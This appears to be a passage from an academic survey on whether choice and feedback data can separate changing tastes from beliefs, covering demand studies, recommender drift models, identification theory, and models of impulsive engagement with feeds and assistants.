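The main objection to the tobacco study is that its "taste" includes beliefs. The shift α(t) captures every reason for buying less tobacco apart from price and income. Suppose a smoker gets $12 worth of enjoyment from a pack, and would put the harm at $6 a pack if they were certain that smoking causes heart disease. If they think the link is 20% likely, a pack is worth $12 − 0.2 × $6 = $10.80 to them. If health warnings raise their estimate to 80%, it is worth $7.20. This $3.60 drop is enough to account for the shift in the cigarette and cinema example, yet the smoker enjoys cigarettes and values their health as much as before.

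British smokers did receive such news. Adams and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 25.8% in 1984 to 80.6% in 1996. The reported share rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated. The 1984 figures are inconsistent, because the overall share is lower than the share in either group. Still, awareness clearly rose steeply, and the gap between the education groups roughly doubled. If news drove the decline in smoking, the more educated should have cut back more, and the researchers found that they did.

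Adams and colleagues don't deny this. They say the pattern suggests a link between acquiring information and changing tastes, and leave a formal test to later work. They call an anti-smoking campaign a "taste tax" because it reduces purchases as a higher price would. They say they wanted to help governments choose between taxes and information campaigns, and for that purpose it can make sense to group everything other than price. But with this grouping, the study measures changes in beliefs and tastes combined, and gives no reason to think that taste in the narrower sense used here changed at all.

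The same difficulty arises beyond tobacco, in choices under risk. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) examines such choices when they don't quite fit expected utility theory. An analyst can make them fit by allowing small errors in the person's beliefs, in their utilities or in the prices they faced. The paper proves that all three kinds of error can account for the same sets of choices, with errors of the same size.

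### Red meat and chicken

In the 1980s, many people in the US and Australian meat industries believed that health worries had turned consumers against red meat. People were eating less beef and more chicken, and several statistical studies seemed to confirm that tastes had changed. Those studies assumed a particular equation (a functional form) for how purchases respond to prices and income, then tested whether its coefficients stayed constant. If the equation is wrong, the coefficients can drift even if tastes stay the same.

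Chalfant and Alston (1987), in *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, avoided this problem by applying the revealed preference test directly, with no equation. In 72 quarters of Australian data on beef, chicken, lamb, mutton and pork, from 1967 to 1984, they found only two pairs of quarters that contradicted each other, both by tiny margins. In one pair, each quarter's bundle would have cost less than people spent in the other quarter, but by under 0.1%. The mutton data were unreliable, and adjusting the mutton figure by 1% in one quarter and about 6% in another removed both contradictions. Annual American data from 1947 to 1983 produced no contradictions.

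Price changes were a simple alternative explanation, since chicken had become cheaper in both countries while beef had become more expensive. If people had been avoiding red meat for their health, they should have eaten less pork too, but pork consumption rose in Australia and stayed roughly level in the United States. Chalfant and Alston concluded that earlier studies had rejected particular equations without ruling out stable tastes.

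Their American result is much weaker than their Australian one. Two purchases can contradict each other only if each bundle was affordable when the shopper bought the other, and rising incomes make that rare. People could already have afforded the later bundle in the earlier period in 1,088 of the 2,556 pairs of Australian quarters, but in only 73 of the 666 pairs of American years. Chalfant and Alston tried to correct for this by scaling each period's quantities down in line with growth in spending, and still found no significant contradictions. But this meant assuming that purchases of every meat grow in proportion to total spending, which brings back some of the guesswork they wanted to avoid.

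Even the Australian result shows only that stable tastes could explain the data. If people came to like chicken more while it was getting cheaper, their purchases would pass the test, like those of the smoker who stopped liking cigarettes when the price doubled. Opposite changes in different households can also cancel out in national averages. Chalfant and Alston are right that the earlier evidence for a change in taste was poor, but they go too far when they say there are no changes to account for.

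The two studies are compatible because the meat study tested whether one ranking could explain a whole country's average purchases, while the tobacco study estimated how much tastes must differ, across groups as well as over time, if everyone starts from the same base. The tobacco study supports this view better because smoking fell by more than prices could explain, though health news could explain much of the rest.

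### Tracking drift in recommender systems

Engineers who build recommender systems track changing tastes for a more practical reason, to predict what each user will like next. Their models usually assume that tastes persist even as they drift.

An influential early example is Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, which used more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 movies between 1999 and 2005. The model starts with a baseline. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 more than average, and Joe usually gives 0.3 less, then the baseline for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.9. The model then adds a term for how well the movie matches Joe's tastes, represented by a list of numbers that might capture, for instance, how much he likes comedy or action. Each of these numbers can change over time:

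taste on a given day = lasting taste + gradual trend + deviation for that day

Joe's overall tendency to rate high or low has the same three parts. The model estimates all the parts together by finding the values that best predict known ratings, with a penalty for large values to keep it from fitting noise.

Allowing for change over time improved the predictions. In the largest version of the model, the typical error (root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses) fell from 0.891 stars to 0.880. Though the drop is small, a version with 10 taste numbers per user that allowed for change predicted ratings better than a simpler model with 200 taste numbers that did not.

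In a test of the baseline alone, most of the improvement came from modeling deviations that lasted a single day. Adding a gradual trend in each user's generosity reduced the error from 0.977 to 0.973, and adding the one-day deviations reduced it to 0.961. Koren suggests these deviations may reflect a user's mood, the influence of one rating on the next, or another family member using the account.

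Koren also tried giving older ratings less weight, as engineers often do when tastes drift. Predictions were best when older ratings kept their full weight, partly because many old preferences persisted and partly because old ratings still help to show which movies appeal to the same people. This is good evidence that many preferences persist, as the view assumes. It also suggests that an engineer looking for what a user stably wants should model the changes explicitly and keep the old data.

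But a model can track a change in ratings accurately without showing why it happened. In early 2004, the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6, perhaps without any change in taste. Koren's possible explanations include better recommendations, which would have led people to movies that suited them, and new labels on the stars, so that five stars meant "loved it" instead of something like "superb movie".

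More recent systems use language models to describe a user's history. *MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) divides Amazon customers' histories in electronics and in clothing, shoes and jewelry into calendar months, and has a language model turn a written description of each month into a list of numbers. It then combines the customer's recent state, the direction of change since the previous month and a prediction for the next month. In a test on about 99,000 customers, it did about as well as the best existing method, scoring 0.0643 against 0.0641 on a standard measure of ranking quality. Removing any one of the parts designed to track change made almost no difference, so the test gives little evidence that modeling the direction of change helps.

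Bae's measure of drift also shows how easily such systems can mistake ordinary shopping for changing taste. In an average month, 92% of the items in a customer's history were new to that customer, and the mix of product categories differed greatly from the month before. But someone who buys headphones in June and boots in July may have had the same tastes all along, and not bought headphones again because they already had some.

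The same limitation applies to the user who switched from short answers to long ones between January and April. A drift model would predict more long answers in May whether the user had lost trust in short answers or had come to like reading sources. The forecast could be right in both cases, at least until the user saw new evidence about accuracy. The model also would not show whether the assistant had caused the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tries to isolate a recommender's influence by estimating how users' preferences would have changed without it.

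### Changes that people expect in themselves

People sometimes act on the expectation that their tastes will change. A smoker might buy single packs, even though a carton is cheaper per pack, because they know they would smoke too much with a carton in the house. *On the identification of changing tastes* (Mihm and Ozbek, 2019) proposes a way to infer such expectations from choices. The method relies on the idea that even when tastes change, people often still prefer options that are better in some clear sense, such as more money rather than less.

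Such precautions can help to separate tastes from beliefs. Rational learners can't expect their best guess to move in a known direction, so a smoker who pays extra to guard against tonight's craving must expect their appetite to change rather than to learn something new about cigarettes. This inference can fail because people can misjudge their future tastes, and because a cautious buyer can foresee that a brand will become more attractive as it becomes familiar, even if their tastes stay the same.

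An assistant's users could take similar precautions. Someone who reads long answers late at night and regrets it every morning might set the assistant to give only short answers after midnight. That setting would reveal more about what the user expects of themselves than another month of clicks, but a log entry like Meta's doesn't include it.

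## The view that ordinary choice records cannot separate tastes from beliefs

Learning models assume that tastes stay fixed, while the tobacco study in effect assumed that beliefs did. A third group of economists argues that some such assumption is unavoidable. They argue that even an analyst who saw a person's choice from every possible menu, and knew that the person never made a mistake, couldn't separate the person's beliefs from their tastes. The argument is a short proof, and much of the later work is about finding additional data that would make the separation possible.

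### Two users who always choose alike

In the example of short and long answers, a right answer was worth the same whatever the question, but some questions matter more than others. Suppose a user asks both plain and tricky questions and can't tell in advance which kind a question is. Long answers are always right, while short answers are right on all the plain questions and none of the tricky ones.

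Ana thinks 80% of her questions are plain and the rest are tricky, and a right answer is worth the same to her on either kind. Ben thinks only half of his are plain, but help with those is worth much more to him because they come up at work, while the tricky ones are mostly idle curiosity.

| | Chance that a question is plain | Value of short answer (plain, tricky) | Value of long answer (plain, tricky) | Expected utility, short against long |
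|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 10, 0 | 7, 7 | 8 against 7 |
| Ben | 50% | 16, 0 | 11.2, 2.8 | 8 against 7 |

Ben's values are Ana's multiplied by the ratio of her probability to his, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for plain questions and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for tricky ones. The same trick works for any number of possible situations, or states. Write p(s) for the probability of state s, u(s) for the value of an option's outcome in that state, and q for any other set of probabilities that gives each of those states some chance. Then:

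sum over states of q(s) × [u(s) × p(s)/q(s)] = sum over states of p(s) × u(s)

A person with probabilities p and values u gives every option the same expected utility as a person with probabilities q and values u × p/q, because the q's cancel. If the assistant added a medium answer worth 9 to Ana on plain questions and 5 on tricky ones, it would be worth 14.4 and 2 to Ben, and both would give it an expected utility of 8.2. Ana and Ben would agree on every menu an analyst could offer them.

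Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, points out that the standard axioms of choice don't help either, even those that economists introduced to ensure that values don't vary by state. The axioms restrict only choices, and Ben makes the same choices as Ana, so he satisfies every axiom that she does.

Using Ana's description as a convention, as some theorists suggest, is harmless only while both descriptions predict the same choices. The predictions can differ once users learn something new. Suppose Ana and Ben both learn for certain that 60% of their questions are plain. Ana now scores short answers 6 and long ones 7, so she switches to long ones. Ben scores short answers 9.6 and long ones 7.84, so he keeps choosing short ones. A company that wants to know how users would react to published accuracy figures therefore needs to know which description is true.

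Vaguer evidence would not separate the two users. Suppose the assistant puts a warning label on some short answers, three times as often for tricky questions as for plain ones. By Bayes' rule, seeing the label lowers Ana's probability that the question is plain from 80% to 57%, and Ben's from 50% to 25%. Ana then scores the short answer 5.7 and the long one 7, Ben scores them 4 and 4.9, and both open the long answer. The label changes both users' odds by the same factor, so Ben's scores remain a rescaled version of Ana's.

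### Why betting with money doesn't settle it

The usual remedy is to assume that something, normally money, is worth the same in every state. Köszegi and Rabin's coin flip needed that assumption, and for a coin it is hard to doubt. In other cases it is plainly wrong. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman who can bet on whether her husband will recover from paralysis caused by a neurological illness. Extra money is worth more to her if he recovers. Suppose it is worth twice as much, and she is indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if he recovers and one that pays $100 if he doesn't. She then believes he has a one in three chance of recovery, because 1/3 × 2 equals 2/3 × 1. An analyst who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would wrongly infer that she thinks his chance is one in two.

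Even the currency of a bet can affect the probability that an analyst infers from it. In an example that Baccelli takes from earlier work, a dollar and a euro are worth the same if some event happens, but a dollar is worth only half a euro if it doesn't. Someone is indifferent between winning $100 if the event happens and winning $100 if it doesn't. An analyst who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers that the event has a probability of one half, while one who assumes that euros do infers one third from the same bets.

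A version of the sick-spouse story comes from letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, who devised the best-known method for inferring probabilities from choices. Savage conceded that the problem was serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

Tsakas proposes something better, which is to have the wife bet on a related fact that she has no stake in. Suppose the husband is in a trial of a new drug, and she knows that he had a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. If the drug has no side effects, then once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he took. A bet that pays only if he recovers, and depends on which he took, therefore reveals how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. Another bet does the same for the case in which he stays paralyzed. Suppose her answers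 are 60% and 40%. They have to average out to the known 50%, so:

chance of recovery = (0.5 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.5

From this, Bayes' rule implies that she thinks he has a 40% chance of recovery if he got the placebo, which is also the chance she would have given him without the trial. The method fails if she thinks the drug makes no difference, because the calculation then divides by zero. The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but a much more believable one.

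An assistant's developer could copy the design by randomly choosing which of two models writes each short answer. Users may not mind which model wrote an answer, even if they care a great deal whether it is right. The developer would then need to record users' bets on which model wrote an answer, with some bets paying out only if the answer proves right and others only if it proves wrong. No feedback log contains such bets, though a paid study could collect them.

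Theorists disagree about whether less artificial choices could separate tastes from beliefs. According to Baccelli, one common position is that choices reveal beliefs only about events the person can influence, and another is that theorists should give up on choices and ask people what they believe. Baccelli argues that influence over an event can be enough for choices to reveal beliefs about it, but isn't necessary.

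### Choosing a menu, then choosing from it

Another approach is to watch people decide which options to have before they choose among them. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, study a diner who first picks a restaurant and later orders, without knowing in advance whether they will want steak or salad. The beliefs at issue are about the diner's own future tastes. The diner values a menu by its best dish in each possible mood:

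value of a menu = sum over moods of (probability of the mood) × (value of the best dish on the menu in that mood)

Suppose a diner is indifferent between a restaurant that serves only steak and one that serves only salad. They may expect to want each dish half the time and care equally about getting it. Or they may expect to want salad only one time in five, but mind missing it four times as much as missing steak. We can't tell these cases apart from the choice of restaurant, because it depends only on how likely the diner is to want each dish multiplied by how much they care about getting it. Orders alone show how often the diner wants salad, but not how much getting it matters to them.

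Ahn and Sarver prove that the two records together uniquely determine the probabilities, and also the values, apart from the choice of units and zero points. If this diner orders salad on one visit in five, missing the salad must matter four times as much as missing the steak.

That conclusion assumes that the diner forecast their own orders correctly, which the data can only partly test. If adding a dish makes a menu more attractive, the diner must sometimes order it. Conversely, if the diner sometimes orders a dish, and not just to break a tie, adding it must make the menu more attractive. A diner who never foresaw wanting salad, but sometimes orders it, would fail the second condition. But a diner who expected to want salad half the time, and turns out to want it one time in five, would pass both. An analyst using the method would then mistake a bad forecast for a strong feeling about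 salad. Ahn and Sarver acknowledge this. They call their matching of beliefs to later orders a normalization, and defend it as less artificial than assuming that values never vary.

An assistant's log would need to record which kinds of answer users chose to have available and link those choices to what they opened later. A settings page might offer short answers only, long answers only, or both. The full theorem requires far more menus, including some that contain lotteries. It also assumes that people never prefer a smaller menu, which rules out cases of temptation, such as a user who turns off long answers after midnight to avoid reading them.

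Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, separates tastes from beliefs using only the earlier choice, provided that this choice can depend on some public fact. For example, a retailer signs a contract today that lets them choose among several order quantities tomorrow. The quantities offered may depend on a published index of consumer confidence, but not on demand, which only the retailer will observe.

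Suppose the index is equally likely to be high or low. The retailer considers two improvements to the contract, both useful only if demand is high. The first applies when the index is high and the second when it is low, and the retailer finds them equally attractive only if the second is twice as large. The profit from a given improvement at high demand doesn't depend on the index, so it cancels out of the comparison. The retailer must therefore think high demand twice as likely when the index is high as when it is low. Suppose similar trade-offs show that the retailer thinks low demand a third as likely when the index is high as when it is low. The only beliefs that fit both ratios are an 80% chance of high demand if the index is high and a 40% chance if it is low.

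The method fails if the index contains no information about demand, because the retailer's choices then reveal only the product of probability and profit, as the diner's did. With more than two possible tastes, the public fact has to shift beliefs in correspondingly more ways. For an assistant, the relevant data would be rules that users set in advance, such as "offer me a sourced answer whenever the confidence label is low." The label would have to change what users expect without changing how much they value a right answer, and the log would have to show which trade-offs users accepted between labels.

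### What repeat choices reveal

Feedback logs contain sequences of choices, so results about sequences seem more useful. Frick and colleagues illustrate their results with buyers who choose between brands x and y in two successive periods.

| First purchase | Share of buyers | Buy x next | Buy y next |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| y | 20% | 60% | 40% |

The table shows two patterns that are easy to confuse. Consumption inertia means that some of the people who chose a brand choose it again when they face the same pair, as 90% of x-buyers and 40% of y-buyers do here. Consumption persistence means that a brand does better among its previous buyers than among everyone else. Brand y, for example, gets 40% of its previous buyers and only 10% of the rest.

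Frick and colleagues prove that, within their model, inertia characterizes people who are learning about a fixed taste, and persistence characterizes people whose tastes change but tend to stay near their recent values. Learning implies inertia because rational learners can't expect their best guess to move in a known direction. Someone who now thinks y is better than x must see some chance of still thinking so next time, because if every possible piece of news would turn them toward x, they should already prefer x.

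The brand record shows both patterns, and each explanation fits it exactly. In the learning version, y-buyers expect y to be better by 1 point. There is a 40% chance that news will raise y's lead to 4 points and a 60% chance that it will put x ahead by 1. The average is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, as the rule requires. X-buyers expect x to be better by 1 point, with a 90% chance that its lead will become about 1.2 points and a 10% chance that it will trail by 1. In the version with changing tastes, 30% of people keep their old taste and 70% draw a new one, which favors x six times in seven. So 60% of y-buyers switch to x, and 90% of x-buyers stay with it.

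Inertia is also a very weak requirement. Even if only 1% of y-buyers bought y again, learning could still explain it if they had learned that y was better by 199 points. The analyst can assume differences of any size because the purchases don't reveal them. Much the same freedom made Ana and Ben indistinguishable. In a two-brand record like this one, the learning explanation fails only if nobody in one of the groups repeats a purchase.

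Learners do not have to show persistence either. Suppose each group of buyers has a 60% chance of finding that the other brand is slightly better and a 40% chance of finding that their own is much better. Then 60% of those who bought x choose y next, but only 40% of those who bought y do. An engineer who infers persistent tastes from loyal users in a log is concluding more than the theorem supports.

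Frick and colleagues also have a sharper test, which requires people to commit in advance. Suppose a y-buyer must decide today what to buy both this week and next. They can take x twice, y twice, or one of each in either order. A learner who now thinks that y is better expects, on average, to think so next week as well, so they take y twice. Someone with changing tastes may instead plan to take y now and x next week. In the version above, a y-buyer has a 60% chance of wanting x next week, and they will plan this switch if they care about both brands equally strongly. Frick and colleagues prove that people in their model are learning about a fixed taste exactly when they never choose a mixed plan while both constant plans are available. The proof also requires a pair of outcomes that everyone always ranks the same way, such as more money over less.

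For the user who switched to long answers between January and April, the test requires a choice that no ordinary log records. In January, the assistant would have to ask the user to choose the format of the answers for both months, with short in both and long in both among the options, and then keep to that choice. A user who opens short answers in January and long ones in April has made no such commitment, so the switch could reflect a change in tastes or a change in beliefs.

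The main model also assumes that past choices have no effect on the person, so it excludes habit and experimentation, both of which are likely among users of an assistant. A taste for variety could also be mistaken for a change in tastes, since someone who tires of things quickly might plan one week of each brand without any change in what they like.

Lotteries offer a partial remedy. Frick and colleagues distinguish what a person chose from what they then received. Suppose some users tick "either format is fine," and the assistant picks one for each at random. These users all made the same choice, so if those who got long answers later behave differently from the rest, receiving long answers must have changed them. The comparison would not show whether their tastes or their beliefs changed. It would also require the log to record each user's choice, the odds and the format delivered.

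Records with varying menus allow one more check. In a second version of the brand example, a third brand, z, is on sale in the first period and takes 5% of buyers, all of whom would otherwise have bought y. The x-buyers are the same people as before, so 90% of them should still buy x again. If merely seeing z changes their later purchases, the model is wrong. Similarly, if an assistant tries out a third format that takes no users away from short answers, the people who open short answers should behave afterwards as they would have without it. An engineer could run this check with a randomized trial and a log of every option shown on the screen.

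Comparing users who have different options is riskier, because users often choose those options themselves. Frick and colleagues imagine two schools. At one, parents choose between home care and a private after-school center, and 20% pick the center. The other school also offers a cheaper program, yet 30% of its parents pick the center. An extra option can't make the center more attractive to the same parents, so the share is higher because the two schools attract different parents. When a school admits by lottery, an analyst can study parents who applied and lost, since they resemble those who got in. For an assistant, the equivalent would be users who asked for a new feature and missed out only because the company was giving access at random.

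### Checking choices against what happened

A log could also record outcomes, but the first case in Lu (2015), *Random Choice and Private Information*, doesn't need them. In this case, everyone shares one fixed taste, but each person has private information. The analyst offers a safe alternative and varies its value. Suppose a right short answer is worth 10 to everyone and a wrong one 0. If 30% of users still pick the short answer when the safe alternative is worth 8, those users must think it at least 80% likely to be right. Repeating this with alternatives of every value reveals the whole distribution of beliefs.

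An assistant could approximate the method by randomly varying the length of its long answers, since extra reading time makes a reliable answer a less valuable safe option. But users differ in how much they mind reading, and an analyst who assumes they all mind it equally will mistake those differences for differences in belief.

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, lets tastes vary as well as beliefs, and adds a record of what happened after each choice. This makes it possible to test whether people's beliefs are correct. Suppose a long answer is worth 7 to users, a right short answer is worth 10, and a wrong short answer is worth 0. Users then open the short answer only when they think it is at least 70% likely to be right. If the short answers they open turn out to be right 55% of the time, some of these users must be overconfident, whatever private information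 each of them had, because with correct beliefs those answers would be right at least 70% of the time.

The test is powerful, but it assumes that values don't vary by state, so it gives the wrong result for Ben. He thinks only half of the short answers are right, but he opens them because he cares most about the questions they get right. If half of them are right, his belief is accurate, but an analyst who assumed he had Ana's values would conclude that he thought 80% were right and was overconfident.

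In one of Duraj's examples, an employer hires one group of applicants more often than another, although both groups do the job equally well. The employer may underestimate one group or may simply prefer the other, and either would produce the gap in hiring. Duraj argues that an analyst can tell these explanations apart with choices from many different menus, matched with outcomes. The theory requires an outcome after every choice, including decisions not to hire, but a real employer never finds out how rejected applicants would have done. The maker of an assistant has an advantage because its engineers can check the short answer that the user didn't open. To apply the method, they would need a log containing both answers, a verdict on whether each was right, and a range of alternatives that varied independently of what users knew.

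Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, allows values to vary by state and shows that choice frequencies under two information treatments, one strictly more informative than the other, can identify both values and beliefs. If the analyst knows how the information relates to the true state, one treatment is enough.

How often users open the long answer can tell them apart even when a single choice cannot. Suppose the warning label appears on 60% of short answers to tricky questions and 20% of those to plain ones. Ana and Ben both open the long answer whenever they see the label and the short one whenever they don't. If Ana is right about her questions, she will see the label 28% of the time, and if Ben is right about his, he will see it 40% of the time. This reasoning works only if users' beliefs match the real frequencies, which is what Duraj's test was designed to check.

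Tsakas objects that this approach requires many independent repetitions, which rules out one-time events such as an election or the husband's recovery. That is less of a problem for an assistant, because people bring it similar questions every day. Engineers would have to assign the labels at random, record which label each user saw, and know how often each label was right.

### A few choices by people with the same information

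Most of these results start from choice probabilities, meaning how often people pick each option from each of a great many menus. The results about sequences also need those probabilities after each possible history. No single user supplies that much data, so in practice analysts pool many users and treat the share who chose an option as a probability. This assumes that people who look alike in the log have the same tastes and sources of information. Frick and colleagues interpret their data as coming from a large population in which each person goes through each sequence once. Even if an analyst established that such a population was learning about fixed tastes, the analyst would still not know what any particular user wanted.

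Deb and Renou (2021) need only a few actual choices, but the choices must come from several people who have the same information. In their example, two employers read the same six applications, three from men (m1 to m3) and three from women (f1 to f3), and decide whom to interview.

| Applicant | Who offers an interview |
|---|---|
| m1 | both employers |
| m2 | employer 1 only |
| m3 | neither |
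| f1 | neither |
| f2 | employer 2 only |
| f3 | both employers |

Both employers want to interview only productive applicants, but they may differ in how much they mind wasting an interview or missing a good candidate. Each therefore says yes when an applicant's chance of being productive is above their own cutoff. Because they read the same files, they agree on that chance, so the employer with the lower cutoff should say yes to everyone the other says yes to. Different cutoffs therefore can't explain why only employer 1 wants to interview m2 and only employer 2 wants to interview f2.

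The results for men and for women are each consistent on their own, but employer 2 has the higher cutoff among men and employer 1 has the higher cutoff among women. Each employer must therefore use more than one cutoff, or the two don't share the same beliefs. Deb and Renou call this suggestive evidence that the employers' preferences depend on gender, and they didn't need to know how good any applicant was to find it.

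Because the method uses so little data, it cannot recover what the employers knew. It also depends heavily on the assumption that they all knew the same things. If each employer may have private information of any kind, every possible table fits the model. Deb and Renou also consider an intermediate case, in which private signals differ in strength but always favor the same conclusion. The choices can then still contradict the model if the fact people are learning about never changes, but not if it can change over time, as when an assistant's accuracy shifts with each update.

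This test requires a log in which several people judge the same answers with the same information. Ordinary users rarely meet this condition because they ask different questions and know different things. Paid annotators come closer. Suppose one annotator accepts an answer about taxes and rejects one about medicine, while another does the opposite. If both worked only from the same reference material, they probably weigh mistakes differently in the two subjects. Between ordinary users, the same disagreement might only reflect different knowledge, for example if one is an accountant and the other a nurse.

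## The view that clicks and approval depart from what people want

The proof about Ana and Ben relied on the assumption that people always choose what is best by their own beliefs and values. Many users would deny this about themselves. Someone who opens an assistant to ask one question, and is still using it an hour later, may insist that they never wanted to spend that long. On this view, people have stable wants, but their behavior often doesn't reflect them. Their approval can also fail to reflect them, as when they give a flattering answer a thumbs-up.

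Kleinberg and colleagues compared such users to a party guest emptying a bowl of chips. As evidence, they cite experiments in which researchers induced people to stay off social media. Those who stayed off seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

### Two processes in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model a person going through a feed of posts or videos. The model also suits an assistant that ends each answer with a tempting follow-up question, if each answer counts as one item. An item is worth v to the user on reflection, and the time it takes would be worth W if spent elsewhere. After each item, the user still has a use for another with probability q. Once they don't, further items are worth nothing to them, but each still takes time worth W.

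Impulse works item by item. Each item has a probability p of being so tempting that the user goes straight on to the next without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's moreishness. When an item doesn't tempt the user, they stop to think, and leave if they have what they came for. They also think before they open the app, and stay away if they expect the session as a whole, including the part they won't control, to leave them worse off. On average:

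items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the extra ones they consumed on impulse. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is one half, so the user wants two items on average.

| Chance that an item tempts the user | Items wanted | Items consumed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
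| 0% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 75% | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Above 80%, the user would be worse off opening the app, so they quit. A company that kept testing more tempting follow-up questions would see conversations triple in length and then lose the user without warning.

One could not detect the problem from the length of conversations alone. Suppose nothing tempts the user, but better answers raise q from one half to two thirds. The user then consumes three items, the same number as when p is 50%, but gets a value of 6 instead of 3.

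Length of use can mislead even when users don't act on impulse. If an assistant spreads a solution over four answers worth 1.5 each instead of two worth 3 each, use doubles and the net value to the user falls from 4 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content that maximizes use is not the best content for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

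More temptation can sometimes benefit the user. If tempting answers also tend to be better, so that v rises from 3 to 3 + p, the value to the user grows until p reaches about 29% and then falls, while use keeps growing until the user quits. Offering more suggested questions has a similar mixed effect. If each of four suggestions has a 20% chance of tempting the user, there is a 59% chance that at least one will, but four suggestions are also more likely than one to include something useful.

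### What a company can learn from its data

Companies have far more behavioral data than survey responses, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out when the behavioral data can be trusted. A company could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. If they wanted to read two answers but read five, the three extra answers imply that p is 75%. The company could also compare satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction first rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also very moreish. Minimizing regretted use would be a poor goal, though, because regretted use is also zero when people never open the app.

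The number of active users is another clue, since people whose time is worth more elsewhere leave first. In the example, a user whose time elsewhere is worth 1.5 per item would stay when p is 50% and leave when it is 75%. The company would see sessions lengthen and the number of users fall, whereas a real improvement should increase both.

A company could also suggest a break. People who still want more will carry on afterwards, while people staying only on impulse get a chance to leave. If many people leave right after a break, or turn on break reminders themselves, the content is probably moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences depend on the designer's understanding of what a break does and can't come from data alone. A break might also drive away someone absorbed in useful work.

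The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large p is for any real product. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users foresee their own lapses accurately and aren't changed by using the product. They leave habits to later work.

### Refusing something you would enjoy

Some users realize that an algorithm learns from what they open, so they avoid things they would enjoy so that they won't be shown more of them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this benefits them. In the paper's model, the user decides on reflection whether to engage with what the algorithm offers, but impulse determines how long they stay once they start. The algorithm chooses content to maximize engagement.

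One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that can keep people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Suppose that validating conversations last 40 minutes on average and more challenging ones last 10. If a user accepts every offer of either kind, the algorithm will offer validation. To change this, the user must accept the tempting option with a probability below the ratio of the two lengths:

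probability of accepting the tempting option < (average length of the better option) / (average length of the tempting option)

Here the ratio is 10/40, so the user must turn down more than three in four offers of validation. If the user accepted exactly one in four, either kind of offer would produce 10 minutes of engagement on average.

Refusing has a cost, because the tempting option is usually worth something. Suppose a validating conversation is worth 8 to the user and a challenging one 10. If most other people favor validation, the algorithm will offer it by default, and the user can best distinguish themselves by refusing it outright. They give up 8 now to gain 2 on each later occasion. Shirali shows that this pays only if the user's planning horizon is longer than:

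(value of the better option) / (value of the better option − value of the tempting option) = 10 / (10 − 8) = 5 occasions, including the present one

Users with shorter horizons accept validation every time, and in the log they look just like people who prefer it.

A button that lets users signal disinterest with little effort shortens the required horizon. If pressing it takes an effort of 0.5, the horizon falls from 5 occasions to 4.25. The reduction shrinks as the tempting option becomes more absorbing, which is when users most need the button.

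If users behave this way, a log can contain refusals of things they enjoy and acceptances of offers they wish they had never received. But Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies. Users of an assistant often don't know which of their reactions its makers train on, so deliberate steering is probably uncommon.

### Return visits as evidence

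If length of use is misleading, the decision to come back may be more informative, because users often make it away from the screen. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose inferring value from return visits. They assume that each visit temporarily raises the rate of further visits, and that this boost has two parts. One depends on how moreish the content was and fades quickly, while the other depends on how useful it was and fades slowly. At a time t after the visit:

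boost = a₁ × β₁ × exp(−β₁t) + a₂ × β₂ × exp(−β₂t)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of impulse and usefulness, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which their effects fade. A user's overall visit rate is a constant plus what remains of the boosts from all earlier visits. In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. If t is in days and the two strengths are equal, impulse contributes four times as much as usefulness right after a visit, but a fifth as much a day later. An analyst can estimate how moreish and how useful each kind of content is for a user by comparing the content that came before quick returns with the content that came before slow ones.

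Agarwal and colleagues prove that unlimited data would identify both what a user finds moreish and what they find useful. The proof requires that the effects of the two fade at different rates, that the content varies enough, and that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. In simulations, the estimates were very poor when the rates were equal and improved sharply as the difference between the rates grew. Recommending content by its estimated usefulness gave simulated users the highest possible value. Recommending by engagement gave them only about half as much once moreishness and usefulness were even slightly opposed.

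These simulations used far more data than a real user could supply. The test of different fading rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, all from one simulated user. Someone who opened an assistant ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling similar users, which brings back the assumption that people with similar logs have the same tastes.

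A more basic problem is the assumption that lasting effects come from usefulness. The method can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but visit times alone can't show that the slow one reflects what the user wants. A daily habit that someone regrets would also keep them coming back, and the method would count that as usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues exclude long-term addiction from their model and acknowledge that nobody has tested the model in a real setting. They cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, which supports using return visits as a rough guide across many users but not as a measure of what any one user wants.

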